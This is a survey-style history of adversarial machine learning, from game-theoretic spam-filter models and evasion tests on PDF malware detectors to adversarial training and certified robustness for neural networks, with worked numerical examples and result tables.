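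Researchers could now attack a classifier without deriving an exact worst case for it, provided its score had a usable gradient. They could also compare classifiers by how quickly detection fell as the allowed change grew, instead of reporting one error rate on fixed test data. In such a test, the attacker responds to a trained classifier, as in a Stackelberg game where the learner moves first. According to *Potential adversarial samples for white-box attacks* (2019), adversarial research later shifted its focus from methods such as SVMs to deep neural networks.

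A gradient-based search can stop at a local optimum, so a failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust. Even when an attack succeeds, the altered features may not correspond to any real email or working program.

### Tests with working malicious files

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested whether defenses against changes in feature space also stop attacks that alter actual files. It used four detectors of malicious PDF files: SL2013 and Hidost, which look at a file's structure, and two versions of PDFRate, which look at its content and metadata. The main attack altered real files automatically and kept only those that still behaved maliciously when opened in an isolated test system.

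Tong and colleagues defended the detectors by repeated retraining. In each round they attacked the current classifier, added the altered malicious examples to the training data and trained again, until the attack produced no new examples. Li and Vorobeychik showed in 2018 that this works because, when the process stops, the training data already include the adversary's response to the final classifier. The training loss is therefore at least as large as the loss under attack. This guarantee holds only if the simulated adversary responds as the real one would.

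One version of each detector was trained against the real attack, and another against a simulated adversary that changed features directly, with a penalty based on the squared distance it moved them. The table shows the share of 100 malicious test files for which the real attack failed.

| Detector | Original | Trained on distance-based attack | Trained on real attack | Distance-based attack with conserved features |
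| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | 96% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% (no retraining needed) | 100% |

The distance-based model was good enough for PDFRate, but the two structural detectors trained with it missed many files that they would have caught if trained on the real attack. The representation of the file also made a large difference. Recording only whether each PDFRate feature was zero raised robustness from 2% to 100%.

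The last column shows the effect of a small correction. Tong and colleagues identified "conserved" features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function, and prohibited the simulated adversary from changing them. Only eight of SL2013's 6,087 features and seven of Hidost's 961 were conserved. Ordinary feature selection did not find them reliably, since a feature can be a good sign of malware simply because attackers have not bothered to change it. When a sparse classifier chose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved.

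### Whether a wrong cost model is good enough

A cost model can be useful even if it describes the adversary inaccurately, as long as the resulting classifier withstands real attacks. The results of Zhou and colleagues support this view, since their classifiers did well against an attack they had not been trained to resist. Li and Vorobeychik likewise reported in 2018 that retraining remained considerably robust under several wrong models of the adversary.

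Tong and colleagues tested the retrained detectors against other attacks on PDF files and found that training on an abstract model could work better than training on a real attack. One of these attacks evaded most of the detectors trained on the original real attack with every file, but it never evaded those trained on the distance-based attack with conserved features. A model that allows many kinds of change may prepare a classifier for attacks its designers have not seen.

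But the same experiments show that robustness can depend heavily on which changes the model allows. When the model kept the same distance-based cost but did not let the adversary alter the conserved features, robustness rose by 25 percentage points for SL2013 and 30 for Hidost. Performance on ordinary files also improved, because the classifiers no longer had to guard against malware that lacked the parts it needs to work. A rough estimate of the adversary's costs may therefore be enough if the learner knows what the adversary cannot change. For spam, Tong and colleagues suggest that links and attachments could serve as conserved features.

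## How far the models were taken up, and why no further

The game models remained mainly a research topic. In April 2026, the publication registry Crossref listed 103 citations of Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 paper on Stackelberg games, about seven a year. Crossref has no matching figure for the best-known papers on adversarial training, because their conference does not register papers there. As a rough comparison, *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2017 survey of adversarial machine learning, counted more than 150 papers in two years on attacks against neural networks and defenses against them.

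There is no known public record of an email service filtering its mail with one of the games. The closest link is to Strato, a German web hosting company that financed Brückner's doctoral research. Brückner thanks the company for the chance to "translate my findings into practice" and its developers for their patience while he implemented his algorithms. He doesn't say which algorithms, and they may not have been games, because his thesis also covers other methods and he had earlier helped build a conventional filter, trained on millions of emails, for a 2006 competition.

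### Too slow for millions of emails

The best-documented obstacle is the amount of computation the models required. Brückner concluded in 2012 that most of his methods still required a lot of computation and that not all of them could be applied directly to real filters, which learn from millions of emails with hundreds of thousands of attributes. In the general form of the games, the data generator chooses a number for every attribute of every email, so a million emails with 200,000 attributes would require 200 billion numbers. The German Research Foundation, which funded the project from 2010 to 2019, describes the methods as "not immediately practical for large data sets". The second phase was meant to develop versions that could run in parallel on many processors.

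Google's engineers were already working at this scale in 2007. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen wrote in *The War Against Spam* that even a modest email service might have millions of training messages and almost as many features, too many for one machine to hold in memory. Their learning algorithm ran across many processors. They presented it at the same workshop where an early version of Brückner's prediction games was presented.

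Biggio and Roli also consider the game-theoretic models hard to scale. They suggest regularization as a substitute that requires less computation, based on the equivalence that Xu and colleagues proved. They and their coworkers used this approach against evasion in spam and malware detection.

Training time can't be the whole explanation. The linear version of the Stackelberg game should take little longer to train than an ordinary SVM, but there is no sign that providers adopted it either.

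Large providers may have had little to gain from the game filters, whose advantage shrank as the training set grew. No provider is known to have published a comparison, so it is an inference that they rejected the games for this reason. There is also some evidence against it. Even a large provider has few labeled examples when a new spam campaign begins, and Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that could adapt quickly to a small number of samples. The games might have helped there, but in tests they were trained on small samples of old mail and used to filter much later mail, which is a different task from recognizing a campaign in its first hours.

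### Retraining instead of predicting

Taylor and colleagues saw a resemblance to a game, writing that a concerted spam campaign looks like a sequence of moves and counter-moves in which the source and content of the spam can change hourly. But they relied on reacting quickly and did not try to compute the spammer's next move. Google's system used automatic decisions and users' reports to count how much spam and legitimate mail came from each network address and domain. It immediately labeled messages from senders with a very low reputation as spam.

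Later accounts from Gmail describe the same priorities. In *Lessons learned while protecting Gmail*, Bursztein, Lidzborski and Eranti (2016) recommended catch-up mechanisms and an emergency system of fast blocking rules. In VentureBeat's *Gmail is now blocking 100 million more spam emails a day*, a member of the Gmail team praised TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, for letting the team run experiments much more quickly.

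Biggio and Roli call frequent retraining a reactive defense and say that reactive defenses can be more convenient and effective than purely proactive ones in some applications. It is therefore well documented that engineers relied on rapid adaptation and that researchers saw its advantages. The inference that engineers used it instead of the game models is plausible, because the game-based filters' advantage was that they stayed accurate for longer after training, which matters less to a provider that retrains every day.

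Retraining cannot stop an attack that nobody has seen before, and it depends on people reporting spam. If 1,000 copies of a new spam message reach inboxes and 400 recipients report it, a program that treats all unreported mail as legitimate will learn from 600 mislabeled copies and only 400 correctly labeled ones. Taylor and colleagues warned of this problem and used rules of thumb to choose training messages that would reduce it.

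### Costs nobody could measure

The games also needed a transformation cost, which Brückner and colleagues could not estimate from past mail. Biggio and Roli doubted that real attackers pursue the goals the models assign to them, because adversarial learning "is not a (board) game with well-defined rules". They suggested correcting the models by comparing them with observed attacks.

Some of the spammers' most important moves were outside the models and could not have been predicted from a penalty for inserting or deleting words. In 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, spammers began to put their text into attached images, where a filter that counts words could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with text recognition, and spammers then added random noise to the images. According to Taylor and colleagues, as more providers began to authenticate senders,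 spammers opened thousands of accounts at reputable free email services and got people to solve the puzzles meant to keep out automated sign-ups.

The measurement problem is documented, but there is no direct evidence that it kept a company from using the games. Brückner expected the problem to be less serious in areas such as credit card fraud and network intrusion, where experts might know which changes are likely.

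### Benchmarks, code and neural networks

Researchers had public email data in Ling-Spam, the Enron emails and the TREC collections, so a lack of data explains little of why the models were not taken up further. But these collections are fixed, so they can't show how a spammer would respond to the filter being tested. When Brückner chose to study single-round games, he listed among the drawbacks of multi-round games that evaluating them would require playing against a real data generator. A lack of public code may also have slowed others down, but this is conjecture.

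The shift to neural networks explains the course of research better than it explains the choices of email providers. After a 2012 workshop, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues reported in *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2013) that there had been only limited research on provably robust learning methods, and listed such methods among the open problems. Two years later, the discovery that tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network drew many new researchers to the field. Biggio and Roli complain that much of the new work rediscovered what was already known about simpler classifiers.

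Spam filters changed more slowly. Vijayan (2015), in *Google Taps Neural Network Tech to Bolster Anti-Spam Efforts*, reported that Google was adding neural networks to Gmail's existing machine learning. In the 2016 figures of Bursztein and colleagues, a large linear classifier accounted for 91.7 percentage points of a total of 99.9%, hand-written rules for 4.7 and deep learning for 3.5. These figures are incremental, so deep learning alone might have caught much more spam. But Gmail was still using a large linear classifier four years after the 2012 paper on Nash games, so the move to neural networks does not explain why providers passed over game models designed for linear classifiers.

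### Strategic classification

The models arguably had a larger influence, because their ideas spread under other names. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) applied the Stackelberg game to people who want a favorable decision, such as applicants to a school. In their example, the number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, but if schools used this number for admissions, parents could buy books that no one reads. They call Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 paper the most closely related earlier work.

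The learner, called Jury, publishes a classifier f. The applicant, called Contestant, sees it and may change the input x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′) that both players know. Contestant's payoff is f(x′) − c(x, x′). Since f is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. An applicant who would otherwise be rejected therefore changes x only if the change costs less than 2.

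Hardt and colleagues thus kept the order of play, the visible classifier and the known cost. They changed what counts as success for the learner, which now has to classify applicants correctly by their original inputs. They also defined the equilibrium for the whole population instead of the training sample, so they had to prove that a classifier learned from a sample would work on new applicants. The 2011 game used linear classifiers and a squared distance, whereas Hardt and colleagues allowed any classifier and studied "separable" costs of the form

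c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)).

For the books, c₁ and c₂ are both the total price of a household's books, and the cost of a change is the price of the added books.

Separable costs make the problem much simpler. Let m be the lowest value of c₂ among the inputs the classifier accepts. An applicant can get accepted exactly when c₁(x) > m − 2. So whatever classifier Jury publishes, the result after gaming is a threshold on the single number c₁(x). Jury only has to find the best threshold from labeled examples, which is easy even if the true rule is very complicated.

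Suppose each book costs 0.05 and applicants with at least 60 books should be admitted. If the school requires 60, anyone with 21 or more will buy the rest, since 39 books cost 1.95. If it requires 99, applicants with 60 will still buy 39 more, but those with 59 would need 40, at a cost of 2, and won't buy them. The school then admits exactly the right applicants, but everyone with 60 to 98 books must buy some they don't need.

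For general cost functions, finding even an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with costs that roughly reflected the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a review. The method was more accurate than an ordinary SVM, even when the costs were considerably wrong and there was only a little gaming.

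### Performative prediction

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, a more general model that includes strategic classification as a special case. Its connection to the 2011 game is therefore indirect. The choice of weights w still changes the data, which follow a distribution D(w), but the model no longer requires a follower with goals and costs. As the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains, the model assumes that the data respond smoothly and does not focus on what people want. It can therefore also describe predictions that influence outcomes without any attempt at manipulation. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, cites studies of online search and of predictions in Wisconsin's public schools.

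*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) relates the two solution concepts of performative prediction to the older games. Performatively optimal weights have the lowest loss on the data they themselves produce, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium. Performatively stable weights are the best response to the data they produce, as in a Nash equilibrium, so retraining on that data would not change them.

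Suppose a filter has one weight w and loss ½w² − wz, where z measures how informative a feature is. If spammers respond to a larger weight by using the feature less, so that z = 1 − ½w, retraining on the latest data changes the weight from w to 1 − ½w. Starting from 0, repeated retraining gives weights of 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, which approach the Nash equilibrium of 2/3. A learner that anticipates the spammers' response minimizes ½w² − w(1 − ½w) = w² − w and chooses 0.5, so it relies less on the feature than it would at the equilibrium, as in the earlier Stackelberg example.

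If the response is twice as strong, so that z = 1 − w, retraining from 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever, although w = 0.5 is stable. In general, retraining is certain to converge if Lβ/α < 1, where L is how strongly the data respond to the weights, β is the upper limit on how fast the loss's slope can change, and α is the loss's minimum curvature. In the example, α and β are both 1, so the condition is L < 1.

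Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once Lβ/α is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete, or as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. No efficient algorithm is known for such problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists, so the difficulty is not limited to retraining. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly, as in the example, but the hard cases have many weights.

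A stronger regularizer increases α and can bring the ratio below 1, but it also changes the solution. With an extra penalty of ½w², retraining in the second example sets the new weight to (1 − w)/2 and converges to 1/3 instead of 0.5. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows how to recover the original solution when part of the outcome does not depend on the model. With suitable regularization, retraining then converges even when the response is strong, and the learner can calculate the strength of the response from two successive updates. In the example, the regularized weights begin 0, 0.5, 0.25. The second change is −½ times the first, and doubling this to remove the effect of the penalty gives the true response, −1. The learner can then calculate the original stable weight of 0.5. The hardness result concerns the worst case over all possible responses, so this does not contradict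 it.

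## From convex min-max problems to adversarial training of neural networks, 2013 to 2018

Strategic classification kept an opponent with its own goals and costs. Research on neural networks went back to the simpler worst-case model.

It began with a discovery about image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that accurate networks misclassify images after changes too small for people to notice. To find such a change d to an image x, they picked a wrong label y′ and minimized

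c‖d‖ + L(x + d, y′),

where L is the network's loss and c sets how much the size of the change counts. Lowd and Meek's attacker had looked for something similar, the least altered message that passes a filter, but had to learn about the filter by sending test messages. Szegedy and colleagues could use the network's gradient. The altered images, known as adversarial examples, often fooled other networks too, including ones trained on different data. Training on a mixture of altered and ordinary images helped somewhat, but each search took too much computation for extensive experiments.

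### A penalty inside the loss

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. In a linear classifier with many inputs, small changes add up. If an image has 784 pixels, the weights have an average absolute value of 0.05 and the adversary changes each pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction, the score moves by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 3.9.

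For logistic regression, they worked out the worst case exactly. The loss of an example with margin m is log(1 + exp(−m)). If the adversary can change each pixel by up to ε, it can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(ε Σⱼ|wⱼ| − m)).

This is the dual-norm formula from robust optimization, applied to the logistic loss. (The published version also multiplies the penalty by the label, which gives it the wrong sign for class −1.)

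The lasso adds a multiple of the same sum outside the loss function. The table compares the two for weights (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, which give a penalty of 0.7.

| Margin | Ordinary loss | Penalty inside the loss | Penalty outside the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.701 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.103 | 1.393 |
| −7 | 7.001 | 7.700 | 7.701 |

The penalty almost disappears inside the loss for examples that the classifier gets right with a large margin, but outside the loss it stays at 0.7 even when no allowed change could cause an error. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore considered the outside penalty more pessimistic than training on worst-case inputs. On MNIST, they got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, whereas an outside penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on the training data. The 2009 equivalence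 theorem puts the penalty outside the loss because all examples share one budget, whereas in adversarial training each example has its own.

In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) proved two further properties of the inside penalty. First, the worst-case loss is convex in the weights, but the amount by which it exceeds the ordinary loss is not. For a single example with x = 1, label +1 and a budget of 0.5, this excess is 0.16 at w = 1, 0.19 at w = 2 and only 0.007 at w = 10. Second, the penalty does not always keep the weights finite. If some separating boundary is farther from every example than the adversary can move that example, the learner can push the loss toward zero by scaling up the weights without limit, as in ordinary logistic regression on separable data.

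### From one formula to a training method

A neural network has no such exact formula. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss around each input with a linear approximation, whose worst case is

d = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

This fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it gave one network an error rate of 89.4%. They then trained on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on the altered image, recomputing the alteration as the weights changed. The error rate under attack fell to 17.9% for a larger network of the same kind, and error on unaltered images also fell slightly.

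In a control experiment, networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still had error rates of 86% to 90% under attack. Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out in the score, so they rarely resemble the harmful combination. Averaging over random deletions had worked well for deleted features, but those tests also deleted features at random.

Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that their procedure could be seen as minimizing the worst-case error or as learning to play a game. Three groups then made the min-max problem the explicit goal:

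minimize over θ: Σᵢ max over allowed dᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + dᵢ, yᵢ),

where θ stands for all the network's weights.

Huang and colleagues extended the 2014 paper's idea to other losses and norms. In their tests on MNIST with a convolutional network, an attack of Euclidean length 1.5 reduced accuracy to 52% after ordinary training, 91% after training by the 2014 method and 96% after their own. They had trained against Euclidean changes, which may explain part of the difference. They also tried disturbing the output of a middle layer instead of the image, but this worked less well because small changes to the image caused much larger ones in that layer.

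Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived the problem from robust optimization and gave each training example its own uncertainty set. Their method alternates a gradient step that changes the inputs to increase the loss with one that changes the weights to reduce it, so training should take about twice as long as usual. The shape of the uncertainty set determines the attack. For example, if it limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best single step changes one pixel, and they found digits that a network misclassified after such a change.

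They also found a link to the older work on invariances. If the adversary can move an image only along directions in which natural images vary, training limits the slope of the loss in those directions. Tangent propagation uses a similar penalty, but applies it to the slope of the output.

They tested their robust networks on 1,203 altered MNIST digits, all of which had fooled the original network. The network trained with a limit on the change to each pixel classified 80% of them correctly, compared with 77% for a Euclidean limit and 34% for a limit on the sum of the absolute changes. New attacks on the robust networks also succeeded less often, but they took only one step. In one test, they reported about 70% accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true worst-case accuracy must be lower, because an adversary that can change each pixel by more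 than 0.5 can turn every image uniformly gray.

### Several gradient steps instead of one

The gray-image objection comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who used a stronger search called projected gradient descent. For each batch of training images, their method works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of each image.
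2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has moved beyond its limit, return it to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the weights with an ordinary gradient step that lowers the loss on the altered images.

Steps 1 to 4 approximate the inner maximization, and step 5 works on the outer minimization. The 2007 online algorithm of Teo and colleagues had the same structure but used an exact search over a list of transformations instead of gradient steps.

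The next table shows why one step is not enough. It gives a large network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, when the attacker can change each color value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The training in the last row used seven steps.

| Training | No attack | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
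| Against one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against seven-step attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on one-step attacks was more accurate on those attacks than on ordinary images, yet a 20-step attack fooled it every time because it had learned to recognize only a narrow set of alterations. Training against the multi-step search gave real protection but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight percentage points. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", and later networks have exceeded it. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, their network was 98.8% accurate without an attack and 89.3% accurate under the strongest one they tried.

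Thresholding partly explains the MNIST result. The first layer of the trained network used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of these compared single pixels with a threshold. Since MNIST images are almost purely black and white, this removes many small changes. But when Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, a multi-step attack still fooled it on every test image.

Network size also mattered. Small networks trained against the multi-step attack assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. The free-range SVM of Zhou and colleagues had apparently failed in the same way on web pages when its training assumed a strong attack. A larger network can represent a more complicated boundary, which a linear classifier cannot do.

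The search may not find anything close to the worst input. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. It ended at many different altered images, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands projected gradient descent also withstands any other attack that relies on gradients. The experiment is good evidence that a gradient search couldn't easily reach much worse inputs, but it can't rule out isolated ones that the search misses.

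### Danskin's theorem

Step 5 treats the altered images as fixed while it changes the weights. But the worst alteration depends on the weights, so it is not obvious that this step lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justified the step with a theorem that Danskin published in 1967.

Let g(θ, d) be the loss with weights θ and alteration d, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over all allowed d. The theorem requires that the allowed alterations form a closed and bounded set, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exist everywhere and vary continuously with θ and d. If only one alteration d* attains the maximum, then

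gradient of φ at θ = gradient of g(θ, d*) with d* held fixed.

A small change in the weights moves d*, but because d* maximizes g, a small shift in d* has no first-order effect on g. For example, if g = θd − ½d², the maximum is at d = θ, so φ = ½θ², which has slope 2 at θ = 2. With d fixed at 2, the slope of g in θ is also 2.

This shortcut requires the learner to minimize the same quantity that the adversary maximizes. Suppose the ½d² term appears only in the adversary's objective. The adversary still chooses d = θ, but the learner's loss is now θd = θ², which has slope 4 at θ = 2. Holding d fixed incorrectly gives a slope of 2. For this reason, the learner in Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game had to account for how the data generator's response changes, whereas adversarial training can ignore that change.

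If several alterations attain the maximum, the slope of φ in a direction h is the largest value of h · (gradient of g) over all of them. Mądry and colleagues concluded that stepping against the gradient at any one maximizer lowers the worst-case loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in which such a step does not lower the loss at any learning rate.

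Suppose, for example, that a classifier has two weights, u and v, both zero, and that two possible alterations lead to losses of 1 + u + v and 1 − 2u + v. Both losses start at 1. The gradient of the first is (1, 1), so a step of 0.1 against it gives u = v = −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.8, but the second rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering only v by 0.1 would have reduced both to 0.9. The original proof showed that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but it was a mistake to infer from this that moving against the gradient lowers it. The inference can fail at a kink, such as the point here where the two losses are equal.

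To fix this, Latorre and colleagues combine the gradients from several adversarial examples, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. In the small case, two thirds of the first gradient plus one third of the second, (−2, 1), gives (0, 1), and a step against this combination lowers both losses. Their method improved robustness faster early in training. But projected gradient descent still gave better results for the common networks that combine ReLU units (which output the larger of zero and their input) with batch normalization. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this.

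The older linear models did not have this difficulty. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes that when the loss is convex in the weights for every alteration, the gradient at any maximizer is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. The tangent with that slope therefore never rises above the worst-case loss. A single step may still raise the loss, but solvers for convex problems can use subgradients to reach the global minimum. The fast solver for FDROP, the method for deleted features, worked this way.

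Neural networks also violate the theorem's other conditions. A ReLU unit has a kink at zero, so the loss isn't differentiable everywhere. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks, but it still requires an alteration that maximizes the loss. Any other alteration can be useless for training. For example, if the loss is max(0, θd) with θ = 1 and d between −1 and 1, the worst alteration is d = 1, where the slope with respect to θ is 1. A search that starts at d = −0.5 finds a loss and a slope of zero, so neither the attack nor the training makes progress.

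Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their search finds only local maxima, but argued that each is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the step still protects against an adversary confined to that region. This protection is weaker than what the min-max problem requires. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise says that the theorem does not strictly apply, but defends the method because it works well in practice against the kind of change used in training.

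### A convex bound on what a network can do

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) minimized an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of searching for harmful inputs. A low bound guarantees a low loss under every allowed attack.

Only the ReLU units make the inner problem hard, since everything else in the network is linear. Suppose a unit's input a always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its true output is max(0, a). Wong and Kolter let the output h be any number that satisfies

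h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

For l = −1 and u = 1, an input of 0 may produce any output from 0 to 0.5. The enlarged set contains every output the real network can produce from the allowed inputs, and finding its most harmful point is a linear program. If the correct class still has the highest score at that point, no allowed change to the input can make the network misclassify it.

This program has about as many variables as the network has units, and the learner would have to solve it for every example and every wrong class. As in FDROP, duality avoids that work. Any choice of the dual variables gives a valid bound, so the learner doesn't have to find the best one. The dual also has almost the same structure as backpropagation, the pass through the network that computes gradients. Wong and Kolter set the dual variables by a simple rule and then compute a bound on the damage in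 one backward pass. The dual norm appears here too, since the damage done at the input is ε times the sum of the absolute values that reach the input layer in this pass.

FDROP's relaxation to fractional deletions was exact, but this one can give a bound far below the true minimum margin. Consider two units that receive the same input a, between −1 and 1, and a margin of 0.3 − h₁ + 2h₂. In the real network, both outputs equal max(0, a), so the margin never falls below 0.3. The linear program allows a = 0, h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0, which gives −0.2. Fixing the dual variables by the rule lowers the bound to −0.7. The input is safe, but neither bound can prove it. Training reduces this problem because it favors weights for which the bound is tight.

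The table shows results for networks trained this way. The error under the strongest possible attack lies between the last two columns.

| Data set | Limit per feature | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, robust training | Error under gradient attack, robust training | Guaranteed maximum error, robust training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
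| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity data | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

On MNIST, the guarantee is strong and the method reduces accuracy only slightly, although the limit is a third of the one Mądry and colleagues used. On images of clothing, the error without any attack more than doubles. The guarantees are close to the error that an actual attack achieves, while those of the minimax probability machine were often too weak to use.

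The main obstacle was the amount of computation. The method finds l and u for each unit by working through the network layer by layer, with one pass for every input dimension and more for the units whose input can have either sign. Training on MNIST took about five hours and required between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Wong and Kolter called the method completely infeasible for ImageNet, which contains much larger photographs. They also pointed out that a limit on each pixel does not cover rotations or specially made glasses that fool face recognition.

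### Charging the adversary for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the inner problem easy by changing it. Instead of limiting the alteration, they charged the adversary for it. The learner minimizes the average over the training examples x of

φ(θ, x) = max over z of [L(θ, z) − γ c(z, x)],

where c(z, x) is the cost of changing x into z, such as half the squared distance, and γ is the price per unit. This resembles the transformation cost in the prediction games. But here the learner's objective also includes the adversary's cost, which makes the game zero-sum, so the learner can use Danskin's theorem.

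If γ is large enough, the maximization has a single solution that gradient steps reliably find. For example, with a loss of 1 + z + z², the input x = 0 and the cost ½z², the adversary's objective at γ = 3 is 1 + z − ½z², which has a single peak of 1.5 at z = 1. At γ = 1, the objective is 1 + z + ½z², which has no maximum. In general, γ must exceed the largest rate at which the slope of the loss with respect to the input can change. The maximizer is then unique, as Danskin's theorem requires.

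Sinha and colleagues proved that training under this condition approaches a point where the average φ has zero slope, at the same rate as ordinary training of a non-convex model. An imprecise inner search adds only a limited error. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual.

The method also gives a certificate. For any γ, if the data distribution shifts by a Wasserstein distance of at most ρ, the average loss is at most

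γρ + average of φ.

For example, if γ = 3, ρ = 0.1 and the average φ is 0.5, the average loss on the training data cannot exceed 0.8 after such a shift. Sinha and colleagues extended the certificate to future data from the same source, which Wong and Kolter did not do.

These guarantees require a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU units, for which finding the worst alteration is NP-hard. They also require a large γ, so they cover only small to moderate changes. The certificate limits the average distance that inputs move, so an adversary could leave most inputs alone and move a few very far. Wong and Kolter saw no clear way to translate it into a guarantee for a fixed limit on the change to each image.

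### Who cited the earlier work

Szegedy and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues cite no work on robust optimization and none of the spam games, so they probably repeated older research rather than drawing on it. The 2014 formula for logistic regression looks like an independent rediscovery, since robust optimization had produced the same worst-case margin for interval data in 2003. Huang and colleagues also proved their own version of Danskin's theorem, using a result from a 2012 paper on a different kind of learning problem. Any of the three groups may have known of the older work without citing it, but nothing in their papers suggests that they did.

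The influence of robust optimization is documented from 2015, when Shaham and colleagues wrote that it had inspired their method. They cited the papers of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor on support vector machines and the lasso, and the standard textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. The equivalence results they cited do not apply to their own method, because it gives each example a separate budget and trains a nonlinear network. Mądry and colleagues traced the min-max formulation to Wald and cited the same textbook. Wong and Kolter cited the textbook and the 2009 paper on support vector machines, and noted in a footnote that the penalty inside the loss was already well known in robust optimization. Sinha and colleagues described adversarial training as a heuristic form of robust optimization and built their own method on research into Wasserstein distances.

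There is much less evidence that the game-theoretic models influenced this work. None of the papers from Szegedy and colleagues to Wong and Kolter cites Dalvi and colleagues, Lowd and Meek, Globerson and Roweis, or Brückner and Scheffer. The closest link is the 2017 preprint by Mądry and colleagues, whose references include the 2016 doctoral thesis of Torkamani, who had worked with Lowd on robust structured prediction. *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) describes attacks on neural networks as a zero-sum game with a leader and a follower, and *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) cites Lowd and Meek alongside the new work on neural networks. But the min-max approach was already established by then, so these two papers are not evidence that the earlier games helped to shape it.

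### What carried over and what was lost

The table compares the neural network methods with the earlier worst-case methods for linear classifiers, such as FDROP and the SVM with bounded errors.

| | Linear classifiers before 2013 | Mądry and colleagues | Wong and Kolter | Sinha and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learner minimizes | Worst-case loss | Worst-case loss | Upper bound on worst-case loss | Worst-case loss minus the adversary's cost |
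| Limit on changes | Separate for each example | Separate for each example | Separate for each example | None, but the adversary pays for distance |
| Inner problem | Exact, by formula, sorting or duality | Local maximum from gradient steps | Upper bound from duality | Close to exact if the loss is smooth and the price high |
| Outer problem | Convex | Not convex | Not convex | Not convex |
| Guarantee after training | Exact worst-case loss on the training data | None | Maximum error under any allowed change | Maximum average loss for a limited shift of the distribution |

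## The search for equilibria in adversarial training, 2019 to 2026

The two sides of adversarial training resemble players who repeatedly respond to each other, but the procedure does not guarantee that they settle at an equilibrium or that one exists. Brückner and colleagues' earlier proof that the equilibrium is unique covered only costs that are convex in each player's own choice, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.

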